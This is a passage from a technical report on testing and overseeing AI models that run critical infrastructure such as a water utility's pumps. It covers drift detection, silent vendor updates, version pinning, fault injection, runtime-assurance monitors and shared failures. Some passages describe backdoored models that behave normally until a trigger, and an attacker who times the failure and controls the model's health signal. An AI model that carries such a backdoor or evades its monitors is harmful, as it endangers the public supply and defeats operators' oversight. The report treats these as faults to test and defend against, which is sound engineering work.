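To catch the worn pump, the company has to check the model's recommendations. Suppose an engineer checks ten randomly chosen recommendations a day, and the error rate doubles from its normal 1%. By the normal approximation, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 790 checks to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. That takes 79 days, during which the model makes about 22,800 recommendations, about 455 of them wrong. If a better model's error rate doubled from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, the test would need about 8,000 checks, which would take more than two years.

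A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for inspecting production lines, updates a running score after each result instead of waiting for a full batch. The score rises with each error and falls with each correct answer. Each step is the natural logarithm of the outcome's probability at the bad error rate divided by its probability at the normal rate. If the normal rate is 1% and the bad rate is 2%, an error adds ln(0.02/0.01), or 0.693, and a correct answer adds ln(0.98/0.99), or −0.0102. Dividing both by 0.0102 lets the test add about 68 points for each error and subtract one for each correct answer.

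The score starts at zero and never goes below it, so a long run of good results can't hide a later decline. At a 1% error rate, the score falls by about 0.3 points per check on average and keeps returning to zero. At 2%, it rises by about 0.4 points per check until it crosses the alarm threshold.

A low threshold gives early warnings and many false ones. The table shows the averages for three thresholds at ten checks a day, with the delay measured from a score of zero.

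| Alarm threshold | Time between false alarms at a 1% error rate | Delay after the rate rises to 2% | Recommendations made during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 points | 890 checks (89 days) | 230 checks (23 days) | 6,600 |
| 210 points | 2,400 checks (8 months) | 380 checks (38 days) | 10,900 |
| 280 points | 5,800 checks (19 months) | 550 checks (55 days) | 15,800 |

The choice depends on what an alarm triggers. Four false alarms a year are tolerable if each one sends an engineer to look at the data for a morning, but they may not be if each one switches off the model. CISA and its partners list alarm errors among the risks of AI in OT because these errors distract operators and can cause unnecessary downtime.

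The delay shrinks in proportion to the number of checks, so 100 checks a day would cut it from 23 days to a little over two. Instruments could handle that number, which people can't easily do. An hour after each recommendation, the company could compare the reservoir's level on an independent gauge with the level the pumps should have produced. A shortfall of 60 cubic metres for every hour of pumping would soon stand out. CISA and its partners suggest a similar approach for maintenance models, using statistical process control (the family of methods that includes CUSUM) to find outliers in the predictions and logging every input and output so that engineers can trace the cause.

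Sensor drift makes it harder to keep test results valid. In *Online Detection of Water Contamination Under Concept Drift*, Li, Malialis and colleagues (2025) treated a sensor offset as drift and used two thresholds to distinguish it from anomalies that could mean contamination. They reported that their method outperformed others on two realistic water networks. The distinction matters for safety because a model that adapts to ageing sensors to stay useful could also adapt to real contamination and stop detecting it.

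### Measured cases

Published before-and-after error rates for models in live infrastructure are scarce. In the nearest case, *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) compared two ways of updating models that forecast how heavily computing capacity will be used: retraining every month, and retraining only when a detector found drift. Retraining only on detected drift reduced the time spent updating the models. It had minimal effect on forecasting performance overall and improved it in some situations.

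One retraining, at around the 2,000th data point, did not help. The forecasts afterwards were poor, possibly because the data did not yet contain enough of the new pattern to learn from. A water company could easily make the same mistake. If it retrained on two years of records a week after the new estate filled up, the new conditions would make up less than 1% of the training data. Even if the company detects a change quickly, it may have to run on the fallback until it has enough new data to retrain.

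There is more evidence about vendors' models, but most of it measures change rather than loss of quality. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises the best-known early comparison, in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also repeated questions to the same version and got a different answer in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases, which gives a baseline for judging differences between versions. The paper also describes a later case, in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

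The provider could point that name at a newer version. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a more troubling case involving a dated snapshot of GPT-4o, which users would expect to stay the same. In the experiment, GPT-4o evaluated agents that adapt themselves, and the main result was a coupling score. In May 2026, the score averaged 1.176 over eight runs, ranging from 0.74 to 1.74. In June, with the same protocol and snapshot name, it was exactly zero in all eight runs.

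The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. Eight runs in each month are enough to rule out chance when the difference is this large, but they can't identify the cause. A result of zero every time could also come from a fault elsewhere in the experiment, such as a program that no longer read the replies correctly. Either way, a conclusion that held in May did not hold in June, and an operator could not have known this from the version name.

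*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such changes happen. A language model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment it might produce next, and some providers reveal the highest of these probabilities. The researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities for the first fragment of each reply. Because these numbers vary slightly even when nothing has changed, the researchers compared the average of 24 readings with the average of the next 24 and flagged a change only when the difference was far outside its usual range.

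They found 37 suspected changes in about 43 model-years, or 0.86 a year for each hosted model. All but three affected models whose weights are public, where users might expect the most stability. The count may be too low because the researchers set a strict threshold. They also had no confirmation from the providers. Nebius, one of the companies they contacted, declined to give details but said it made changes regularly. They saw no change in 6.9 model-years at OpenAI, including on the GPT-4o snapshot in the case above, which they watched from June to December 2025. But by the rule of three, that record rules out only rates above about 0.43 a year.

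The method costs about $0.14 a year for a model priced like GPT-4.1. It works only when the provider returns probabilities, which was the case for 23% of the reachable models on one large gateway. It also can't show whether a change made the answers better or worse, so operators should respond to an alarm by testing the model on their own tasks.

### Controls on a new version

The simplest control is version pinning, which means fixing and recording the exact version in use. Many hosted models can be requested either as a dated snapshot or through an alias that the provider can move to a newer model. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" had covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. They scored nine providers on their public documentation and standard API access. Five documented a snapshot that customers could pin, two published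 a list of which snapshot each alias currently pointed to, and none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one in the safety evaluation. One researcher did the scoring, although a co-author audited the evidence.

A hash allows stronger pinning. It is a short code computed from a deployment's contents, and it changes if the contents change. Abraham and Bucknall point to Replicate, a hosting company that identifies each deployment this way. A water company that runs its model on its own server can do the same. It should also pin the prompts, tools, meter units and software settings, because changing any of them can change the result.

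Pinning lasts only as long as the supplier supports the version. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's hosting service listed a retirement date 143 days later, so two customers with the same model could face different deadlines. Pinning also does not help with the new estate or the worn pump, because the model stays fixed while conditions in the town change. And the company may have to replace a pinned version at short notice to install an urgent security fix.

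Before accepting a new version, the company runs it on a fixed regression suite, a set of recorded situations that it uses for every version. *RADE* (2026) recommends also testing on a fresh set drawn from changed conditions. The fixed set allows a like-for-like comparison, and the fresh set helps detect a model that has become good only at the familiar cases. The paper also proposes a measure, D, the proportion of cases in which two consecutive versions choose different outcomes.

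Suppose the water company's suite has 1,000 situations and the new version chooses a different pump setting in 40. D is 4%, and an engineer can review all 40 in an afternoon. The review could find new faults that the overall error rate hides. If the old version was wrong in ten situations and the new one is wrong in ten different ones, both score 99%, but the new version fails in ten situations that the old one handled correctly. With a language model, the company should first run the old version twice, because some of D will come from the model giving different outputs for the same input.

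After a model update, running the whole test suite is safer than testing only the cases that engineers predict will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) gives little support for relying on such predictions. One candidate signal, based on shifts in the likelihood of an answer, scored 0.80 (0.5 is no better than guessing) on programming tasks for the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5. For the next update, to Qwen3, it scored 0.59 on the same tasks, with an interval that included 0.5.

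The suite also has to check the format of answers. In a small manual study, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata and that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python. Either error could stop the program that receives the output. A database function that passed every test with Sonnet 4 failed one the next day, which was interpreted as a sign of an unannounced change to the infrastructure. But there was only one run each day, so ordinary variation between runs could explain the failure equally well.

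The company should change one thing at a time so that it can tell what caused any new failure. *AI Assurance* (2026) rates changing the model and prompt at the same time as the riskiest kind of update, and recommends isolating each change before testing both together.

Next, the company runs both versions in parallel on live data, but only the old version's settings reach the pumps. Four weeks produce 8,064 pairs of recommendations. If 4% of the pairs differ, an engineer spending two minutes on each needs about 11 hours to review them, compared with 269 hours for the whole set. However, the engineer never sees the cases where both versions make the same mistake. A parallel run also can't show the consequences of the new settings. If the new version would let the reservoir run lower, the parallel run won't include its recommendations at those levels, because the old version keeps the reservoir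 full. The company needs a simulator or a limited live trial to test the effects of the new settings.

In a staged release, the new version first runs live under limited conditions. It might control the pumps only on weekdays from nine to five, with an engineer on duty and the reservoir at least two-thirds full. Two working weeks give 960 recommendations. Even if all are correct, this rules out only error rates above about 0.3%, so the stage is better at finding gross faults than at proving reliability. Nights, weekends and hot weather follow as separate stages.

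Rollback means returning to the previous version if the new one performs poorly. The company must keep the old model and its settings, decide in advance what result will trigger a rollback, and practise it. Restoring the old software but keeping the new meter's units could be worse than running either complete version. Rollback also fails when the town has changed, because the old model is then wrong too, or when the vendor has withdrawn the old version.

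The last control is a list of triggers for retesting. Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds for regulators to use: a change in what a model can do, a measured drift in behaviour, and any change to a component such as a prompt, filter or tool. Their thresholds are only illustrative, but an operator could adapt the idea. The water company would review recent errors after a CUSUM alarm, check units and run the suite after installing a new meter, and run the full sequence for a new model. Six of the nine providers had terms that either barred benchmarking or could discourage it, so before buying, the company should secure a contractual right to test.

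### Approving changes in advance

A company that retrains its model every month would have to seek twelve approvals a year under an ordinary change process. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices avoid this by including a predetermined change control plan in their application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one.

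FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced a December 2024 edition, according to the National Law Review. In both editions, FDA asks for the same three parts: a description of the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and releasing them, and an assessment of their effects.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the plan's description cover a limited number of specific changes and state how often they will happen and whether software will install them automatically. The plan's method covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release. Test data must stay separate from training data. If a new version misses a pass mark and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer records the failure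 and does not release the version. The plan's assessment covers the risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, which is close to the pump model, software recommends ventilator settings and a healthcare provider enters them. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model for patients with a particular condition, so that the settings vary less around the intended values. If the manufacturer follows the plan and meets the pass marks, it can release the new version. If it has to judge the results against a reference standard other than the plan's, it needs a new application, even though the plan covered the change. In another example, retraining unexpectedly enables a patient monitor to predict a crisis. The manufacturer can't claim this ability under the plan, because the plan included no tests for it.

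The water company could use the same structure internally, with an engineering board in the FDA's place. The plan might allow monthly retraining on the latest two years of data, with the same inputs and pump limits. Each new version would have to pass the regression suite and keep the reservoir above 1,000 cubic metres in a simulated heatwave. A new input, a second reservoir or any change to the pressure switch would need separate approval. The plan would also have to comply with the EU AI Act's rule on modified systems where it applies.

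A good argument for this arrangement is that if every retraining needs a fresh approval, engineers will put it off and leave an outdated model in service. But a series of small, approved changes can add up to a large one. If each month's version is allowed an error rate 0.2 percentage points higher than the last, the rate could rise from 1% to 3.4% in a year. The FDA guards against this by having the manufacturer compare each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor. Repeated testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass. If a bad version has a 5% chance of passing, and the company submits twelve in a year, the chance that at least one gets through is 46%.

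Advance approval is therefore justified only when the company can describe the change precisely, when its tests are large enough to detect the harm the change might cause, and when it can reverse the change before that harm builds up. Monthly retraining of the pump model can meet these conditions in ordinary weather, with the pressure switch as separate protection. A vendor's unannounced update can't, because nobody has described it. Updates to a general-purpose language model probably can't either, because they may affect tasks that no one thought to test. A version of the pump model trained and released in winter has been tested on heatwaves only in a simulator, so the board could also require that, whenever the forecast passes a set temperature, the company return to the last version that has handled a real heatwave.

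## Testing what happens when the AI fails

Some failures will get through however carefully the company tests each version of the pump model. A resilience test therefore starts with a failed model and measures what happens to the water supply. The tester might switch the model off, cut off its data or replace its recommendations with wrong ones, then record how long the town would still have water.

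Without a test that deliberately makes the AI fail, a company whose model broke down once every three years would find out whether its fallback works only that often, and only during an unplanned failure. Forcing the failure also avoids arguments about how likely each cause is. A crashed server, a cut cable and an expired software licence all leave the controllers holding their last setting, so one test covers them all.

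A dependable fallback can also be much easier to demonstrate than a better model. Suppose the model fails harmfully once a year and the fallback fails one in ten of those times. The town would then lose water about once in ten years. About 30 switchovers without a failure would support the one-in-ten figure at 95% confidence, and the company could run those on a test bench in a few weeks. Showing that the model alone fails no more than once in ten years would take 30 years without a harmful failure. But, as with the two systems at Sizewell B, multiplying the rates assumes that the failures are independent. A frozen level sensor would make both the model and the fallback fail, because the old start-stop rule reads the same sensor.

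*Framework for AI Resilience through Evaluation of Systems and Technology* (2026), from SERC, a US systems-engineering research network, gives eight requirements for testing an AI system's resilience: degradation detection, root cause attribution, response, evaluation, operator confidence, operator readiness, execution assurance and retesting. Two of these concern the operators, whom an accuracy test leaves out. There is little evidence for the framework so far. In a simulated minefield, a strategy based on it encountered fewer mines than a degraded model did, but almost any sensible response to the degradation should achieve that.

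### A two-hour budget

Four measurements describe how well a service copes. Time to detect runs from the start of the failure until a person or an alarm detects it. Time to switch runs from detection until the fallback has control, including the time people spend deciding. Output lost is the amount of service customers did not receive. Time to recover runs from the start of the failure until the service is back to normal, with its reserves restored.

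The company sets an impact tolerance of two hours without proper pumping. An impact tolerance is the most disruption to an important service that a company will allow, and in some sectors the law requires one. The company chose two hours because it plans never to let the reserve fall below 1,000 cubic metres, which lasts two hours at the average demand of 500 cubic metres an hour. Suppose the model's server fails at that low point, with the pumps off.

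| Step | Minutes | Total minutes | Water drawn from the reserve (cubic metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator notices the falling level | 60 | 60 | 500 |
| Duty manager decides to withdraw the model | 20 | 80 | 667 |
| Engineer restores the start-stop rule | 30 | 110 | 917 |
| Margin | 10 | 120 | 1,000 |

No customer loses water, so the output lost is zero, but the margin is only ten minutes, or 83 cubic metres. Recovery takes much longer than the switch. If the start-stop rule runs the pumps at 600 cubic metres an hour, the reservoir gains only 100 an hour and needs about nine hours to regain what it lost. A second failure during those hours would leave much less time to respond.

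Detection takes half of the time budget and is the easiest part to shorten. An alarm that sounds after three missed recommendations would cut detection from 60 minutes to 15 and the total to 65.

That alarm would not detect a silent error. Suppose the level sensor freezes at a normal reading and the model, which still replies every five minutes, keeps the pumps off as the true reserve falls past 1,000 cubic metres. Staff first learn of the problem two hours later, when a customer calls and the whole budget has gone. The manager takes 20 minutes to decide, as before. Restoring the start-stop rule would not help, because it relies on the same frozen sensor and would also leave the pumps off. If staff need an hour to reach the pumps and start them by hand, the interruption lasts 200 minutes. The town goes short of about 667 cubic metres of water over the last 80 minutes.

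A slower silent error can be even harder to notice. The frozen sensor described earlier left pumping 5% short, and the reservoir took five days to empty, 60 times the two-hour limit. Drift alarms that need days or weeks of results are too slow to meet that limit.

A better check compares the level with the flow meters. With the pumps off and the town drawing 500 cubic metres an hour, the reserve should fall by 125 cubic metres in 15 minutes. If the reading has not moved, either the sensor or a meter is wrong. If detecting the fault takes 15 minutes, deciding what to do takes 20 and sending staff takes 60, the total is 95 minutes, which is within the limit.

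### Faults to create on purpose

All these times are guesses until the company measures them. Engineers measure them by fault injection, which means deliberately creating a known fault and recording the response.

| Fault | How the tester creates it | Response to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Disconnect the level signal | An alarm, and no recommendation based on the gap |
| Stale data | Repeat the last level with fresh time stamps | The comparison with the flow meters exposes it |
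| Corrupted data | Send flow in litres per second, or add false spikes | A check on range or units rejects the reading |
| Slow replies | Hold each recommendation for 20 minutes | Controllers discard late settings and use the fallback |
| Loss of the model | Stop the server with the pumps off, then repeat with them on | Controllers change to the start-stop rule instead of holding the last setting |
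| Silent error | Replace recommendations with plausible settings that pump 20% too little | An independent check or an operator notices |
| Compromised model | Load a test model that behaves normally until a set condition occurs | Separate limits prevent harm, and staff isolate the model and keep the evidence |

The tester should check what the model receives during each fault. Software often fills a missing reading with a zero or with the last known value. A zero would make the reservoir look empty and start every pump. Repeating the last value would turn missing data into stale data, which is harder to detect.

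Late replies can also arrive out of order. If a setting calculated at 7:00 reaches the controllers after the one calculated at 7:10, it could switch off pumps that the newer setting had just started. Each setting therefore needs a time stamp that the controllers check.

Whether a delay matters depends on the equipment. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, used a neural network to control voltage on a simulated microgrid, a small local power grid. The controller had to issue a command every 3.2 milliseconds, but a round trip to the computer that ran it took 4.34 milliseconds, so every command arrived one period late. Most of the delay came from the connection, because the computer was off campus. The same delay would make no difference to pumps whose settings change every five minutes.

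A compromised model needs a harsher test than a silent error, because an attacker can choose when the model fails. Sharma and Pursiainen describe models with hidden backdoors, which seem to work normally until a trigger activates the backdoor. An attacker who knew the town would wait for the morning peak in demand. If demand is then 900 cubic metres an hour, a reserve of 1,000 cubic metres lasts only 67 minutes. The attacker might also control the model's server, including the signal that reports its health, so at least one alarm has to come from outside that server. Staff should also be able to start the fallback with accounts and equipment that the attacker cannot reach.

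Real incidents often combine faults. The seven faults in the table make 21 pairs, too many to try on a working plant but easy to run in simulation.

### From simulation to a live exercise

Simulation comes first because it is cheap and can't hurt anyone. Software simulates the pumps, the reservoir and the town's demand. The company could inject each of the seven faults at each of the day's 288 decision points, which would take 2,016 runs. These runs would show the hours when each fault does the most damage, but not the effects of anything the simulator's builders left out, such as a sticking valve or an operator who is on the phone.

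Engineers can check a simple simulator against a more detailed one. Damare and colleagues did this over 100 runs in each of three arrangements of their microgrid. The two simulators' voltages differed by 0.04% to 0.12% on average, and by 0.21% at most. This is good agreement, although the comparison did not include a live grid.

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, real control equipment runs against a simulated plant. The water company would connect a spare pump controller to a computer that generates the signals a reservoir would send. The controller handles these signals as it would real ones, so the test shows whether it holds its last setting when the server stops, and how long it takes to change over. The test can also expose delays that a test on a single computer would hide. Damare and colleagues found their late commands only because the neural network ran on a separate machine. However,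 the test doesn't reproduce the effects of worn pumps or tired staff.

The company already uses parallel running for new versions of the model and can use it for the fallback too. Parallel running shows that the start-stop rule is still installed, receives live readings and would produce sensible settings. It does not test the changeover or what happens when the rule's settings are applied.

Only a controlled live exercise tests the equipment, the procedures and the people together. The company might switch off the model on a mild weekday after the morning peak, with the reservoir full at 3,000 cubic metres and an engineer standing by at the pumps. It would stop the exercise if the reserve fell to 2,000 cubic metres. At average demand, the reserve would take two hours to fall that far, so staff could use their whole time budget and the town would still have four hours of water left. To measure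 detection fairly, the organisers should not tell the control-room operator when the failure will come, but someone who does know must watch the reservoir level throughout.

A live exercise on a mild day can't show how staff would manage on the night of a storm, and the company can't repeat it often. Even if twelve monthly exercises all succeeded, the company could rule out only failure rates above 22%, at 95% confidence, so it also needs the hundreds of changeovers from the bench. Silent errors and compromised models are best tested only on the bench, where a mistake in the test can't reach customers.

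### Runtime assurance

People spend most of the 110 minutes in the budget noticing and deciding. Runtime assurance automates both steps by checking a controller's commands while it works and taking control away before harm occurs. The best-known form is the Simplex design, which dates from the 1990s. It combines an advanced controller that nobody has proved safe with a simpler one that engineers have verified. A monitor and a switching rule decide which has control:

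1. The advanced controller reads the state of the plant and proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates where that command could take the plant before the next check.
3. If the simpler controller could still keep the plant safe from there, the command goes ahead.
4. If not, the switching rule gives control to the simpler controller.
5. When the plant is well clear of the limit, another rule may hand control back.

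The monitor needs a definition of which states are recoverable, meaning that the simpler controller can take over and keep the plant safe. It doesn't need a model of how the advanced controller works, so the design suits a neural network. For the water company, suppose the morning peak of 900 cubic metres an hour lasts three hours and the pumps can supply 600 an hour under the start-stop rule. The monitor checks every five minutes, and the pumps take up to five more to reach full flow, so there may be ten minutes without pumping. Over the peak, the town draws 2,700 cubic metres and the pumps supply 1,700. The reservoir has to cover the other 1,000, so the monitor must act before the reserve at the start of the peak falls below that level. If people did the switching and took 110 minutes, the reservoir would have to cover 2,000 cubic metres.

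Voltage changes too quickly and in too many ways for such simple arithmetic, so Damare and colleagues used a barrier certificate. This is a function, h, of the plant's state. It is negative in every unsafe state and zero or positive in all the others, and engineers prove that the simpler controller can't let it fall from positive to negative. Any state with a positive h is therefore recoverable. At each check, the monitor uses the current value of h and its rates of change to estimate its value one period ahead under the proposed command. Write ĥ for that estimate and λ for the largest possible error in it. The monitor switches controllers if

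ĥ − λ ≤ 0

It also switches if the plant could leave the range of states for which the engineers calculated λ. Evaluating this formula takes far less computation than calculating every state the plant could reach.

The proof guarantees safety only if the plant starts in a recoverable state and the equations describe it correctly. Damare and colleagues left noise and other uncertainty in the plant's behaviour to future work. If a worn pump lifts 540 cubic metres an hour instead of 600, for example, the reservoir has to cover 1,170 cubic metres during the peak, and a monitor set at 1,000 would switch too late.

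The monitor also needs accurate readings and has to act on time. A frozen level sensor would cause it to fail, along with the model and the start-stop rule. The guarantee covers only the limits the engineers wrote down. A monitor that checks only the reservoir level won't detect that the pressure is about to burst a main.

The microgrid experiment shows how the design performs when most of these conditions hold. The neural network controlled the voltage from a set of solar panels, with a safety limit of 3% either side of 480 volts. In three arrangements of the grid, it brought the voltage to its target in an average of 68 to 81 milliseconds, compared with 102 to 116 for the simpler controller. The monitor did not intervene in these runs, so the added protection did not reduce performance.

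To see how early the monitor would act, the researchers replaced the network with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched after an average of 127.4 periods, about nine milliseconds before the voltage would have crossed the limit at 130.2. A person could not have intervened in that time. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation for such fast grid balancing, as long as designers build in safeguards. They want a person to approve each high-consequence action when restoring a service after a failure.

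The researchers then searched for states in which the network would issue a dangerous command. From 100,000 starting states, they found eight, six and five such states in the three arrangements. All 19 led to a violation when the network ran alone, and none did with the monitor. Nineteen successes alone would rule out only failure rates above about 15%. Most of the assurance comes from the proof, and the experiment checks that the researchers implemented the monitor correctly.

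The design needs a verified simple controller, which limits where it can be used. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the backup is safe. In its case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands. An agent that plans maintenance is a harder case because nobody has a formula that identifies a bad work order. An operator can still limit the agent's actions, for example by blocking any order that would take two pumps out of service at once.

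### Operators who have lost practice

If the level sensor fails along with the model, the water company depends on people who can run the pumps by hand. The more reliable the automation, the less practice they get. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation", and *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* connects it with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot detected faulty airspeed readings and handed control to the crew, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic. Investigators listed a lack of training in manual handling at high altitude as a contributing cause.

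Some skills last better than others without regular practice. A NASA-led team tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator (Werfelman, 2015). Their instrument scanning and aircraft control remained strong, even among those who said they seldom practised. According to the team's paper, *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit*, the pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with mental tasks, such as working out the next navigational step or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks. If the same is true in a control room, staff will probably remember how to start a pump but may be slow to realise that a level reading is false.

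The most widely reported evidence on AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. The clinics then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

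That share fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 examinations.

The study did not randomly assign clinics to adopt AI, so something else may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have found fewer growths, or the new patients may have had fewer to find. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before the clinics adopted it. Lost skill could explain both declines, but so could a change in patients or workload. In Science Media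 Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also advised caution about blaming AI alone.

A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found at least one growth of five millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after its removal. The difference was not statistically significant, though the data are compatible with a moderate decline. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when their performance was measured, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors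 stop using AI.

An operator whose AI model fails is closer to the position of the Polish doctors, because its staff will have relied on the AI until then. Neither study gives a figure that a water company could use. The Polish doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI after its introduction, whereas pump operators may go years without running the plant by hand and so could lose more skill. They could also lose less, because a good checklist can guide them through starting a pump but can't guide a doctor to a growth in the same way. The studies are more useful as a reason to measure unaided performance before introducing the AI, so that there is a baseline for later tests.

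The company would time staff running the pumps by hand before it installed the model, then repeat the drill at regular intervals afterward. The margin is ten minutes, so if the engineer who restores the start-stop rule later needs 45 minutes instead of 30, the work would exceed the original time budget by five minutes. Some drills should include a false level reading, because the pilots had the most trouble with that kind of task.

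The company also has to be able to sustain manual operation. Keeping two people at the pumps around the clock means filling 42 eight-hour shifts a week, which takes nine staff working five shifts each, before allowing for holidays or sickness. A company with four trained people could pass a two-hour drill but fail on the third day of a real outage.

### Recovery

The fallback has to last until the company can safely bring the model back. *Frontier and agentic AI*, a discussion paper from Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, uses the term "trusted recovery" for restoring operations with confidence in identities, systems, data and transaction records. A water company that only restarts its server restores the service but may not remove the cause of the failure.

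After an ordinary crash, the company can reload the approved model and check its hash against the recorded value. After an attack, it first has to find out when the intruder got in, because any later backup may contain the altered model. The hash check helps only if the company stored the recorded value somewhere the intruder could not change it. If the supplier hosts the model, the company may have to wait while the supplier also restores service to other utilities.

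Engineers should also clean the data before the next retraining, by marking the false readings from a frozen sensor and, where possible, replacing them with values from a second gauge. Bad data can affect even a model that is working correctly, and can do so immediately. The pump model uses recent flows as an input, so if a flow meter was faulty during the outage, the first recommendations after the restart could be wrong.

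An outage will leave some work half finished. Recommendations queued during the outage could all reach the controllers when the connection returns, so the company should delete them before it reconnects the model. An agent that takes actions is harder to restart. Suppose the maintenance agent fails after issuing 40 of 100 work orders. If it starts again from the beginning, crews could receive 40 duplicates, and if it marks the batch as finished, the other 60 might never be issued. Staff have to compare the agent's list with the orders crews received. A payments company would have the same problem with transfers, where a duplicate costs a customer money.

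The last decision is when to return control to the neural network. In a traditional Simplex design, the simpler controller keeps control permanently once it takes over, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). Phan, Grosu and colleagues added a way to return control and to retrain the network after it proposes an unsafe command. Damare and colleagues built on that work and returned control only when h, at its current rate of change, would stay out of the unsafe range for a set number of periods. When they required two periods, the retrained networks still failed in some of the states where they had failed before. When they required three or four, the simpler controller stayed in control longer, which gave the networks more examples to learn from, and the retrained networks passed in all of those states. The same states were used for retraining, so the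 result does not show how the networks would handle new ones.

The water company should not retrain its model during an incident, because that would produce a version nobody has tested. It could instead run the restored model in parallel for a day, have an engineer review the 288 recommendations it makes, and wait until the reservoir has refilled. It should rehearse the whole process at least once on a clean machine, using only the backups and the written instructions. If the rehearsal takes 30 hours, the fallback has to run for at least that long, including a night and two morning peaks.

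## Failures shared by many operators

The water company's recovery plan assumes that the supplier's engineers will be free to help. Suppose nine other water companies run the same pump model, and a faulty update stops it at all ten on the same morning. If the supplier's team helps one customer at a time and needs two hours for each, the last company waits 20 hours for its fix to be finished. All ten could have rehearsed this failure and passed, because only one company was calling for help in each rehearsal.

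Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one event makes several systems fail together that would otherwise fail separately. It can start in several places.

| Shared cause | Example across ten companies | What one company's test would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Every copy starts its pumps in the same cheap half-hour | The combined jump in electricity demand |
| Cloud provider | Two suppliers' models stop because both run in one data centre | The suppliers' shared host |
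| Training data | Several suppliers' models learned from the same faulty demand records | Identical mistakes, which a comparison of the models won't expose |
| Software update | A bad version installs itself everywhere overnight | The lack of any neighbour with staff to lend |
| Vendor | The supplier goes bankrupt or ends access | Ten companies looking for a replacement at once |

### The beta-factor model

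Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate the effect of shared causes of failure. Beta (β) is the proportion of a system's failures that come from a cause it shares with other systems. Suppose ten operators each have a 1% chance of an AI failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is about once in 270 million billion years.

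If β is 10%, a tenth of each operator's 1% daily chance of failure comes from the shared cause. That cause then has a 0.1% chance of occurring on any day, so it stops all ten operators once every 2.7 years on average. Even if β were only 1%, all ten would fail together about once in 27 years.

Each operator's own records would show the same three or four failures a year with or without the shared cause. Better models might not make joint failures less likely. If every operator eliminated all its separate failures, its failure rate would fall from 1% to 0.1% a day, but the chance of a joint failure would not change.

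Operators have to compare the dates of their failures to find a shared cause. Among ten independent operators, two or more would fail on the same day by chance about three times every two years, but three or more would do so only about once in 24 years. Five failures on one day would therefore be strong evidence of a common cause.

Showing that a shared cause is rare takes much longer. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 days, or eight years, without a joint failure to show at 95% confidence that the cause makes operators fail together on fewer than 0.1% of days. Pooling the operators' records doesn't shorten this, because ten operators watched for one year provide ten years of evidence about their separate failures but only one year of evidence about a cause that affects them all at once.

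The calculation is crude because it assumes that a shared cause stops every operator. A real cause might stop only four out of ten because the others run an older version. The calculation also leaves out fallbacks, which can prevent a shared AI failure from becoming a shared loss of service. If each operator's fallback fails one time in ten, independently of the others, a failure of all ten AI models would cut off one town on average. If all ten fallbacks run on the supplier's servers, the same failure could cut off every town.

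### How often a supplier is involved
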